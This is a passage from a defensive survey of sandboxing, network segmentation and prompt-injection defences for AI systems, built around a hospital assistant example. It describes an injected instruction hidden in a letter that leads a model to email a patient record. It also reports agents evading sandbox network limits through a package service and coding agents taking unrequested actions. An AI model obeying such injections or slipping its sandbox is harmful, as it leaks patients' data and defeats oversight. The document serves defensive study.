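# Network segmentation and sandboxing of AI systems: isolating inference, retrieval, vector databases and plugins

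## The parts of an AI application and the means of isolating them

An AI application is a group of programs built around a language model. A chatbot that answers from a company's files needs storage for the files, a way to search them, a machine to run the model and, increasingly, code that can act on the model's output. Each separately running part is a component. Isolating a component means limiting what it can read, change or contact, so that an attacker who takes it over does not also gain access to the rest. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything the attacker can then reach or change, and they have two main ways to shrink it. Network segmentation divides a network so that each component can contact only the few others it needs. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact.

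Network segmentation and sandboxing are much older than language models, and most of what protects an AI application is ordinary security engineering. The model adds a difficulty because it receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so a sentence in a document can redirect a program that has real permissions.

### One request through a hospital's document assistant

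Hospital staff might use an assistant to search clinical guidelines, internal policies and patient letters. For example, a pharmacist might ask which blood thinner the cardiologist recommended for a patient, and whether hospital policy allows the drug before surgery.

The question goes first to the gateway, which checks who the pharmacist is and passes the request on. The retriever then converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. The vector database holds an embedding for every passage in the hospital's files and finds those nearest to the question's. The retriever fetches the matching passages from the document store and adds them to the model's input, alongside the question and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Finding relevant documents and adding them to the input is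 called retrieval, and the whole design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Finally, the inference server generates a reply. This program loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and uses them to answer requests.

If the pharmacist also wants a medication review added to the ward's calendar, the model writes a call to a plugin, which is code or an outside service that the model can use to read data or act. Many papers call plugins "tools". Plugins often connect through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The plugin runner gets a credential for the calendar from the secrets store and uses it to execute the call, and the result goes back into the model's input. The system configuration, which governs all of this, consists of the developer's instructions, permissions, settings files and credentials.

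| Component | What it holds | What an attacker gains by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Login sessions; questions and answers in passing | The ability to pose as any member of staff |
| Inference server | Model weights; the prompts of everyone now using it | Those prompts, the weights, and control of every answer |
| Retriever | The right to search and read the files | A choice over what the model sees; often, every document |
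| Vector database | Embeddings, often with the passages and access labels | Clues to the text behind the numbers; a place to plant passages |
| Document store | The original letters, guidelines and policies | Patient records, and the power to alter a policy |
| Plugin runner | Plugin code, temporary files, credentials in use | Whatever the plugins can do, and a base for further attacks |
| Secrets store | Passwords and keys | Entry to every system that accepts them |

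Private information can be recovered from the numbers stored in a vector database. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this attack, called embedding inversion, among the main threats to retrieval. Sharing is another problem, because products such as Milvus serve many tenants at once (customers or user groups whose data must stay separate). A bare search library such as FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may write one, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out. A hospital that builds on such a library has to check ownership and write permissions elsewhere.

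Secrets also don't always stay in the secrets store. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine AI agents (models that call plugins in a loop to reach a goal) at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 keys to outside services. Another's settings file, with all its stored credentials, was open to every process on the machine. When credentials are exposed like this, an attacker who takes over the plugin runner gets the keys too. Maiti moved the credentials into a separate proxy that adds the right key to each outgoing request, so the agent never has one. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in which the sandbox holds only a placeholder. An intruder can still send requests through such a proxy while controlling the agent, but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere.

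Some of the lines between these components are trust boundaries, where data or requests must pass a check because the two sides deserve different levels of trust. In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) split a retrieval system into 11 modules and single out two such boundaries, one where outside documents enter and one where retrieved passages enter the model's prompt. A referral letter from another clinic crosses the first boundary on the day it enters the hospital's store, but it may cross the second only months later, when somebody's question matches it. Nouyep and colleagues also note that internal modules with no outside connection, such as the one that builds the vector index, can still be attacked through upstream input, so closing the vector database's network port does not keep a hostile letter out of it.

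### How the means of isolation work

Programs request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through system calls. Much of isolation depends on what separates a program from the kernel of the host, the machine the program runs on.

Process permissions are the oldest isolation method. Every process, or running program, has a user identity, which the kernel checks before opening a file on the program's behalf. If the hospital runs the retriever and the plugin runner under different identities, the plugin runner cannot read the retriever's settings, provided the file permissions are set correctly. They were set incorrectly in Maiti's fleet. Even with different identities, the two programs still share the kernel, the file system and the network. Programs that run under the same identity have hardly any barrier between them.

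A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the Linux features that create one. Namespaces give the group its own view of process numbers, user identities and network interfaces. Control groups cap its processor time and memory. A system-call filter, which Agache and colleagues consider the most important security boundary, blocks calls that the program should not need. A trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a strict filter breaks software and a loose one leaves most of the kernel exposed. Administrators can tighten a container further by running it without administrator rights and making its main file system read-only, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends. Because the container still shares the host's kernel,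 one exploitable kernel flaw is enough to escape it.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel in between. This one is an ordinary program, written in the memory-safe language Go, that answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself and passes none of them straight to the host. When a program asks for its process number, for instance, gVisor looks it up in its own table. Some requests do need the host, such as reading a file that lives there, and for those gVisor makes a small, fixed set of calls. An attacker would have to break both gVisor and the Linux kernel to escape, and the two have no code in common. Maiti measured 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay in opening a network connection, next to 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model's reply; sequential file reads slowed by about 20 to 40 percent. The host kernel is still there underneath, behind a narrower opening, and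 so is the processor.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. The code inside may use every feature of that guest kernel, because the design assumes the guest kernel is hostile and relies for isolation on the processor's virtualization hardware and a host program called the virtual machine monitor. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in the general-purpose QEMU, and it starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds. It also runs inside a sandbox, in case a guest breaks into it. *SideKernel* (2026) states that an attacker must therefore escape the monitor to reach the host. But the guests on one machine share its processor, which can leak information through a side channel, an unintended signal such as response time or power use. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox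 Environments* (2024) found such a leak from Firecracker in changes of processor speed. Agache and colleagues had already advised operators to switch off some processor and memory sharing, but left power and temperature signals for others to address.

A microVM is not clearly safer than gVisor. *Tracekit Box* treats the hardware boundary as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine is only as safe as the host code that emulates its devices, and that using virtualization hardware does not by itself prove a system secure. gVisor's developers have a product to defend, but their point seems right, and Firecracker's design reflects it by emulating very few devices. For the hospital, the choice matters most at the plugin runner, which may run code that the model has just written. *Containing the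 Autonomous Operator* accepts either gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine for that job and recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, since a reused one can carry contamination from one user to the next.

The inference server is hard to isolate because it usually needs a graphics processor (GPU) for the model's arithmetic. Agache and colleagues left GPU support out of Firecracker. gVisor supports GPUs, but according to its *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it relays driver operations to the host's kernel drivers. An inference server in gVisor therefore shares a large piece of privileged code with the host.

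WebAssembly, a compact instruction format for programs, works at a smaller scale. The runtime that executes a WebAssembly module gives it a private block of memory and access to only the outside functions that the developer supplied. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called IronClaw that runs its plugins this way, with access to one working folder and a list of permitted web addresses. Plugins that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server are not isolated this way. A module typically shares a process with its runtime, so a bug in the runtime or in one of the supplied functions can let the module escape. Agache and colleagues rejected this general type of single-process isolation for Amazon's service partly because customers needed to run arbitrary Linux programs. They also considered it a weaker defence against side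 channels.

Network rules, rather than these barriers, determine which other machines a component may contact. A firewall can let the retriever connect to the vector database and refuse the same connection from the plugin runner. Egress control restricts which outside addresses a component may contact, which limits the routes by which stolen records can leave. Maiti gave each type of agent its own list of permitted destinations. Such lists take work to keep correct because large services often change their IP addresses. A permitted destination can also remain a route out. If the hospital's plugin runner is allowed to post to a messaging service, an attacker with an account on that service may be able to receive the data.

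Encryption protects data from people who lack the key, and its three forms protect against different people. Encryption at rest covers stored files, so a thief can't read a stolen disk or backup. But the running vector database has the key or can request it, so an attacker who controls the database can read whatever it can. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves between two components, but not at either end. Encryption in use, the aim of confidential computing, means that hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program processes it, which shields the data from the machine's operator. The hardware can also sign a statement of what software it has loaded, which the hospital can check before it sends any patient data to a rented server. The program and the operator still share the physical chip and its firmware, including any side channels, and encryption doesn't fix flaws in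 the program itself. gVisor's developers also see no guarantee that memory encryption reduces the attack surface.

### Text that acts as an instruction

Suppose the referral letter from the other clinic contains a line in white type telling the assistant to send the patient's record to an outside address. The retriever finds the letter because it matches a question. The model may then follow the instruction and call the email plugin with the record. The plugin runner executes the call because it has permission to, so the attacker doesn't need to break into any component or escape any sandbox.

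This is prompt injection, text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in a document and not from the user. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could operate the switches by whistling. The telephone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar flaw, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can now prevent it by keeping commands and data apart.

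David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such cure may exist for language models. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate data from instructions. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that outsiders may always be able to trick, and designing for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every plugin the model can call. One resulting rule is that whenever the model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who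 wrote it. Under that rule, the assistant could summarize the clinic's letter but could not send email while doing so.

Models have become more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, though participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker often cannot. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives later figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. These results weaken the case for treating every model as freely steerable, but there is still a case for isolation.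 If the competition's lowest rate held for the hospital's assistant, an attacker who could get 200 letters into the store would expect about one success, which may be enough to lose a patient's record.

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user of an operating system, so the rest of the system must stay safe whatever the model does. They examined four agents and found that every one mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single model context. Ordinary programs exchange data only through explicit channels, but this shared context connects all the plugins, so one plugin's output can influence the next plugin's call.

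Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort such failures by which of five boundaries breaks down first. The user-agent boundary keeps a user's text from gaining the authority of the developer's instructions. At the agent-tool boundary, plugin descriptions and outputs should inform the model without steering it. The agent-execution boundary lies between a decision and the real action, where a check can still stop the action. The agent-agent boundary separates models that work together and might pass along an attacker's instructions. The system-environment boundary ensures that webpages, emails and retrieved documents are treated only as material to read. A boundary is violated only when something that crosses it gains more trust, power or permanence than the boundary allows. In the case of the clinic's letter, the system-environment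 boundary fails first, and the damage then spreads to the email plugin. Jing and colleagues admit that assigning a case to one boundary takes judgement, and warn that a strong defence at one boundary does not make the whole system safe.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about isolation comes from theory, controlled experiments, vulnerability reports, counts of exposed servers or weak settings, and operators' accounts. Theory deals with which components an attacker can reach from which others and how much protection layered barriers add, and its results hold only as far as a real system meets the assumptions. A controlled experiment can measure a barrier's overhead and whether it stopped a known set of attacks, but not how it would fare against untested attacks. A vulnerability report establishes that a particular boundary failed in a particular software version, without showing how often attackers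 used the flaw. Counts of exposed servers or weak settings give a sense of scale, though an exposed server is not necessarily compromised. Operators such as Maiti can describe controls in use over months (90 days in Maiti's case), usually with no comparison group and often as the people who designed the controls. Research on retrieval also focuses mostly on attacks. Of the 43 publications that Nouyep and colleagues analysed, 31 focused on attacks and 9 on defences, so much more is known about how these systems fail than about which fixes last.

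## What security theory says isolation can guarantee

Much of the theory behind isolation dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when many customers shared one large computer and ran programs they had not written. A hospital that installs a plugin from an outside supplier is in a similar position.

### Confinement and covert channels

Suppose the plugin is a dose calculator that needs the patient's weight and kidney function. The hospital can't refuse it the data but wants to stop it from passing the data on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) named this the confinement problem, which is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson treated a program that gives wrong results as a separate problem. Unlike wrong results, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

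Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner has a right to, such as the bill, in which a program could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant for communication. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program can read the message from the machine's performance. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the developers of an early shared operating system, describes another covert channel, in which one process fills a shared table and another checks whether the table is full. The dose calculator could do the same with the plugin runner's temporary disk space if a plugin with internet access used the same disk.

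The simplest rule that guarantees confinement forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since it rules out even requests to the operating system. A weaker rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. The trusted programs must then block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow it unreasonably.

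Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how fast a covert channel can carry data. At one bit per second, a patient record of 50,000 characters would take more than four days to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two minutes. A slow channel that is tolerable for bulk records is therefore still dangerous for keys, which is another reason to keep credentials out of the plugin runner.

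### Design principles from 1975

By 1975, testers had found ways into many general-purpose systems, and no known method of construction reliably excluded flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published that year, therefore offered eight practical principles drawn from experience in its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. The table applies them to the hospital's vector database.

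| Principle | What it asks for | At the vector database |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | A design small enough to inspect | One short piece of code checks permissions |
| Fail-safe defaults | No access unless a rule grants it | A passage without an access label stays hidden |
| Complete mediation | A check on every access | Repeated searches get a fresh check, even when the answer is in a cache |
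| Open design | No reliance on a secret design | The attacker may know which product the hospital uses |
| Separation of privilege | Two keys, held apart | Two people must approve a bulk export |
| Least privilege | Only the permissions the job needs | The retriever can search but cannot write |
| Least common mechanism | As little sharing between users as possible | Psychiatric notes have their own index |
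| Psychological acceptability | Protection that people use correctly by habit | Access labels come from the staff directory, so nobody types them in |

Fail-safe defaults make mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually keeps a document from somebody who needs it, and that person complains, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access lets the wrong person in, possibly without anyone noticing. Least privilege limits the damage from an error or attack, and it also shortens the list of programs to inspect when somebody misuses a permission. Least common mechanism limits what users share, because anything shared is a possible path for information between them. None of the eight principles is a theorem, and a hospital could follow them all and still have a flaw in its permission check.

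### Authority from two sources

Even a program with few permissions can use them on behalf of someone who shouldn't have them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file in that directory, named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

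In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two parties and could not indicate whose it meant to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the right to use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user with no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write its output there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

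The hospital's retriever can easily become a confused deputy because it often has the right to read every file. If a student nurse asks about a colleague's sick leave, a retriever that searches with its own permissions may fetch the personnel file. With capabilities, the gateway would issue a ticket for only the files the nurse is allowed to read, and the document store would require that ticket for each fetch.

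Tickets offer less protection when a language model holds them. A pharmacist might legitimately give the assistant one ticket for a patient's record and another for the email plugin, but a malicious referral letter could still cause the model to use them together. The hospital would have to withhold the email ticket while the model reads the letter, as David C's rule about dropping privileges requires.

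### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined isolation mathematically in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They described a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of commands and a starting state. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another, *out*, gives what each user sees in each state.

Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the whole sequence. For a group of users *G*, let purge(*G*, *w*) be the same sequence with all of *G*'s commands deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with a group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*:

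view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*G*, *w*))

Under this definition, nobody in *H* can tell whether *G* did anything. It applies in one direction only, so *H* may still affect what *G* sees. According to SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the definition has given a formal basis to military rules for keeping classification levels apart.

Suppose *G* is the psychiatric ward, *H* is the rest of the hospital, and both use the same inference server. The equation can hold if the server handles each question separately and *out* contains only the text of the answers. If *out* also includes the time each answer arrives, a long question from psychiatry can make the equation fail. The surgeon whose question is next in line gets the same text, but later than in the purged sequence. Fixed time slots for each group could restore the equation, but the processor would sit idle during a group's slot when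 that group had nothing to ask.

The guarantee covers every possible sequence of commands, which testing cannot do. But Goguen and Meseguer assume that *out* contains everything the system gives its users. They exclude whatever users learn by other means, as well as authentication and the inference of secret facts from permitted ones. A proof that used the text-only version of *out* would be correct but would not protect the psychiatric ward against leaks through timing.

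### Blast radius as reachability

The parts of an assistant have to affect one another to do their work, so noninterference between all of them is impossible. The hospital can still estimate how far an attacker could get from each component by drawing an arrow from one component to another whenever the first may open a connection to the second. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can take over any component they can contact.

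On a flat network, each of the assistant's seven components can contact the other six, which makes 42 one-way connections. The pharmacist's request needs only six of these, and a segmented network could allow those six and block the rest. The table lists the six connections and shows how many other components an attacker can reach from each starting point.

| Component taken | Arrows in the segmented network | Reached, flat | Reached, segmented |
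|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | To the retriever | 6 | 6 |
| Retriever | To the vector database, document store and inference server | 6 | 5 |
| Inference server | To the plugin runner | 6 | 2 |
| Plugin runner | To the secrets store | 6 | 1 |
| Vector database | None | 6 | 0 |
| Document store | None | 6 | 0 |
| Secrets store | None | 6 | 0 |

With segmentation, an attacker who starts at the plugin runner can reach only one component, the secrets store, instead of six. The attacker may get the document store's password there but has no network path on which to use it. An attacker who starts at the gateway gains as much as before, because every request begins there.

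Now suppose the hospital adds a server from which all seven components download software updates. The firewall needs an arrow from each component to the server. But the components run what they download, so whoever controls the server can control them, and the graph also needs an arrow from the server to each component. A compromised plugin runner can then reach seven other machines, the update server and the other six components. If the new server only collected log entries and sent nothing back, the plugin runner would reach only two. Shared storage can also connect segments even when no machine has been taken over. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an incident in which agents at OpenAI used a package service to communicate between separate sandboxes.

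Replies are another route that a map of permitted connections leaves out. The plugin runner can't open a connection to the inference server, but the model reads the plugin's output, which may contain a prompt injection. If each of the original six arrows also ran backwards for replies, the plugin runner would again have a path to all six other components. This path is narrower than an open connection because an attacker can send only what fits in a reply, and the recipient can check it. But a firewall that permits the request will usually let the reply through.

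### The arithmetic of layered barriers

The hospital might put two barriers around the plugin runner, such as a sandbox and a network filter. Suppose each fails against 1 attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail against 1 attack in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Independence is a strong assumption. One administrator's password may control both barriers, or both may depend on the same kernel. Suppose each barrier fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. The shared cause then has probability 0.001, and each barrier fails separately with probability 0.009. The chance that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. That is almost 11 times the 0.0001 chance under independence.

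A third barrier with the same weakness would improve this only to about 1 in 999, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Keeping two barriers but cutting the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would improve it to about 1 in 5,050. The hospital would therefore do better to apply separation of privilege, by giving the sandbox and the filter separate administrators, than to buy another barrier that the same person controls. These numbers are only illustrative. Attackers don't choose their attempts at random, and they can repeat an attack once it gets through.

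### The model as an untrusted component

A barrier that depends on a language model's judgement has the same difficulty. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) starts from the trusted computing base, the parts of a system on which its security depends. Traditionally these are predictable, such as hardware and the kernel. If the hospital relies on the model to refuse hostile instructions, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

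Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on the model itself to enforce security rules. First, a model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time still leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. Second, nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. Third, models represent text as points in a continuous space, which attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. They therefore favour predictable controls outside the model, though they accept that training a model to resist attacks is also useful.

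*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from largely the same group, works this out in more detail. A program called a reference monitor checks every action the model requests against an explicit policy before it is carried out. Like Pirch and colleagues, the paper assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. It also treats the model as a possible attacker that the monitor must withstand, just as a kernel must withstand hostile programs. The monitor, the sandbox, the host operating system and the policy must still be trusted, so a flaw in any of them can undo the protection.

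One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of any sandbox. The paper replies that the sandbox in the OpenAI escape broke known principles, because the package service could send outside requests on the agents' behalf and so the network restriction did not cover every route. This diagnosis is fair, but it makes the paper's position hard to refute, because almost any escape will turn out to involve some broken principle. The paper's better argument is that people can read and analyse a policy, and that removing a permission never allows something the old policy forbade, provided that enforcement works, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

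### When a permitted action is the wrong one

A monitor can confirm that the assistant may add a medication review to the ward's calendar, but that permission doesn't show whether the review is for the right patient. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that many mechanisms check whether an action is allowed in general but not whether the user wants it now. One of the surveyed studies counted harmless but unrequested actions by coding agents. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of the task's limits from the prompt, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent, even though every action was within the agent's permissions.

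Least privilege answers part of this objection. If the assistant can only add one entry to one ward's calendar, for a patient the pharmacist has selected, it cannot delete other entries or book a review for somebody else. It can still choose a bad time or write a misleading note. Narrower permissions reduce the harm a wrong action can do, but the assistant needs some discretion to be more useful to the pharmacist than filling in the calendar by hand.

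Permissions this narrow are also hard to write. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent that must comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by now the agent's context may contain text from strangers. Clearing the context is safe but throws away useful work. If the context is kept and a model helps write the new permissions, a stranger's text might influence them.

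Another limit of access control is that it only covers who may have the data. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go, so that a patient's letter could inform an answer to the pharmacist but not an outside email. But because a language model mixes everything it reads, the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs, and before long every output has every label. This problem is older than language models. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes a system called ADEPT that gave each new file the highest classification of anything used to create it. CaMeL and FIDES, which control data flow outside the model, are designed to keep the labels more precise.

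### From the proof to the running system

A proof about isolation applies to a mathematical description of a system. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that somebody must also verify that the code matches the design, including details such as how it handles interruptions and memory. This is harder for security than for many other properties. Engineers often develop a program by refining a design in steps, and *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that these steps tend not to preserve security properties. For instance, a design might not specify the order of search results, and a programmer might choose an order that reveals which hidden documents exist.

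Even correct code enforces only the policy as written. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise says that verifying that a policy captures what its users intended is an open research problem.

A configuration change can undo a guarantee even when the code stays the same. If an engineer lets the plugin runner connect to the retriever during a test and forgets to remove the rule, the segmented network has seven permitted connections instead of the six in the design. A compromised plugin runner can then reach five components, including the document store, instead of one.

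## Experiments on keeping user content separate from system instructions

Even if a hospital sets every permission correctly, its model may still read the developer's instructions, the pharmacist's question and a stranger's letter as one stream of text. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by training the model to follow instructions only in certain parts of its input, or by building the application so that the model choosing the actions never reads the letter. Most of their experiments report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted prompt injections that achieve the attacker's aim, and the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes.

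### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, with special tokens marking whether each came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a plugin. These tokens did not establish which instruction the model should follow when two conflicted. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, therefore trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message first, the user's message second and plugin output last.

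To train the model on instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the developer had made the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction found while browsing the web as conflicting.

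Resistance to attack was up to 63 percent higher than in a model given the same training without these examples, with the largest gain in protecting the system prompt. It was also up to 34 percent higher for kinds of attack that the training had left out. The model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the training, was much less effective.

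Later work has added levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and penalizes violations of higher-level rules more heavily. All such training depends on applications labeling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to text that an application puts under a privileged marker. If the hospital's developers pasted retrieved letters into the system message, they would give each letter the developer's authority.

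### Structured queries and preference training

Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, and Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried the same with language models in *StruQ*. Their front end joins the prompt and the data with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so the data cannot contain an exact copy of the boundary. They then fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they planted a second instruction in each example that came with data and trained the models to ignore it. They then tested the models on 208 examples, each with a planted instruction to print a particular word, and counted how often the models printed it.

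StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely, but this does little to make the attacker's answer less likely, because a model can produce an enormous number of other texts. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, a follow-up with the same first author, trained on both answers. Each example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a good answer *g* to the real instruction and a bad answer *b* to the injected one. Training minimizes

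−log σ( β [ log( p(*g* | *x*) / p₀(*g* | *x*) ) − log( p(*b* | *x*) / p₀(*b* | *x*) ) ] )

In this formula, p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good answer over the bad one more strongly than it did before. A short program can assemble the examples from an existing dataset, so nobody has to grade the answers.

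SecAlign damaged larger models that use plugins. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Meta-SecAlign* using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data. SecAlign cut the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. Its training examples always had the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request. With the repaired version, which places about half of the injections at the beginning and uses the model's own answers as training targets, the model completed 84.5 percent of the tasks. The group could not fully explain why it did better than the undefended model, and other models showed no such gain.

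### Separate representations for instructions and data

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same whether the token appears in an instruction or in data such as a letter. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged but rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and changes each pair (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). The model can then recognize data from its first layer onward, and the rotation adds no parameters to train.

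Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of 9,160 examples. A model scored well if it followed the instruction when it appeared in the instruction part and ignored it when it appeared in the data part. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than comparison models that had role markers and a prompt explaining them.

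| Defence | Model | Attack or test | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-7B | Strongest handwritten attack | 96% | 1% |
| StruQ | Llama-7B | Computer search using the model's internals | 97% | 58% |
| SecAlign | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Strongest computer-optimized attack | 97% | 8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | Computer search using the model's internals | 98.1% | 47.1% |
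| ASIDE | Average of several | Injections in text documents | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| ASIDE | Average of several | StruQ's style of attack | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. ASIDE's smaller reductions are still notable because its training included no attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but did much worse against attacks that a search had tailored to the defended model.

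### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safety training). They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

- Against two defences that only change the prompt, success rose from as low as 1 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95 percent.
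- Against StruQ, the attack succeeded in every case tested.
- Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2 to 96 percent on AgentDojo.
- Against four detectors that scan text for injections, it exceeded 90 percent for three and reached 71 percent for the fourth.
- On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the participants in a public competition, taken together, in all of them.

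The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. The 96 percent therefore reflects what a persistent attacker could do, not the chance that one hostile letter would get through at the hospital. The original 2 percent did not measure that threat. A later comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a smaller gap. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones.

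Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that training a model on a few handwritten attacks may not protect it against new ones, and that training on a much broader, automatically generated set gave more general protection.

### Two models and an interpreter

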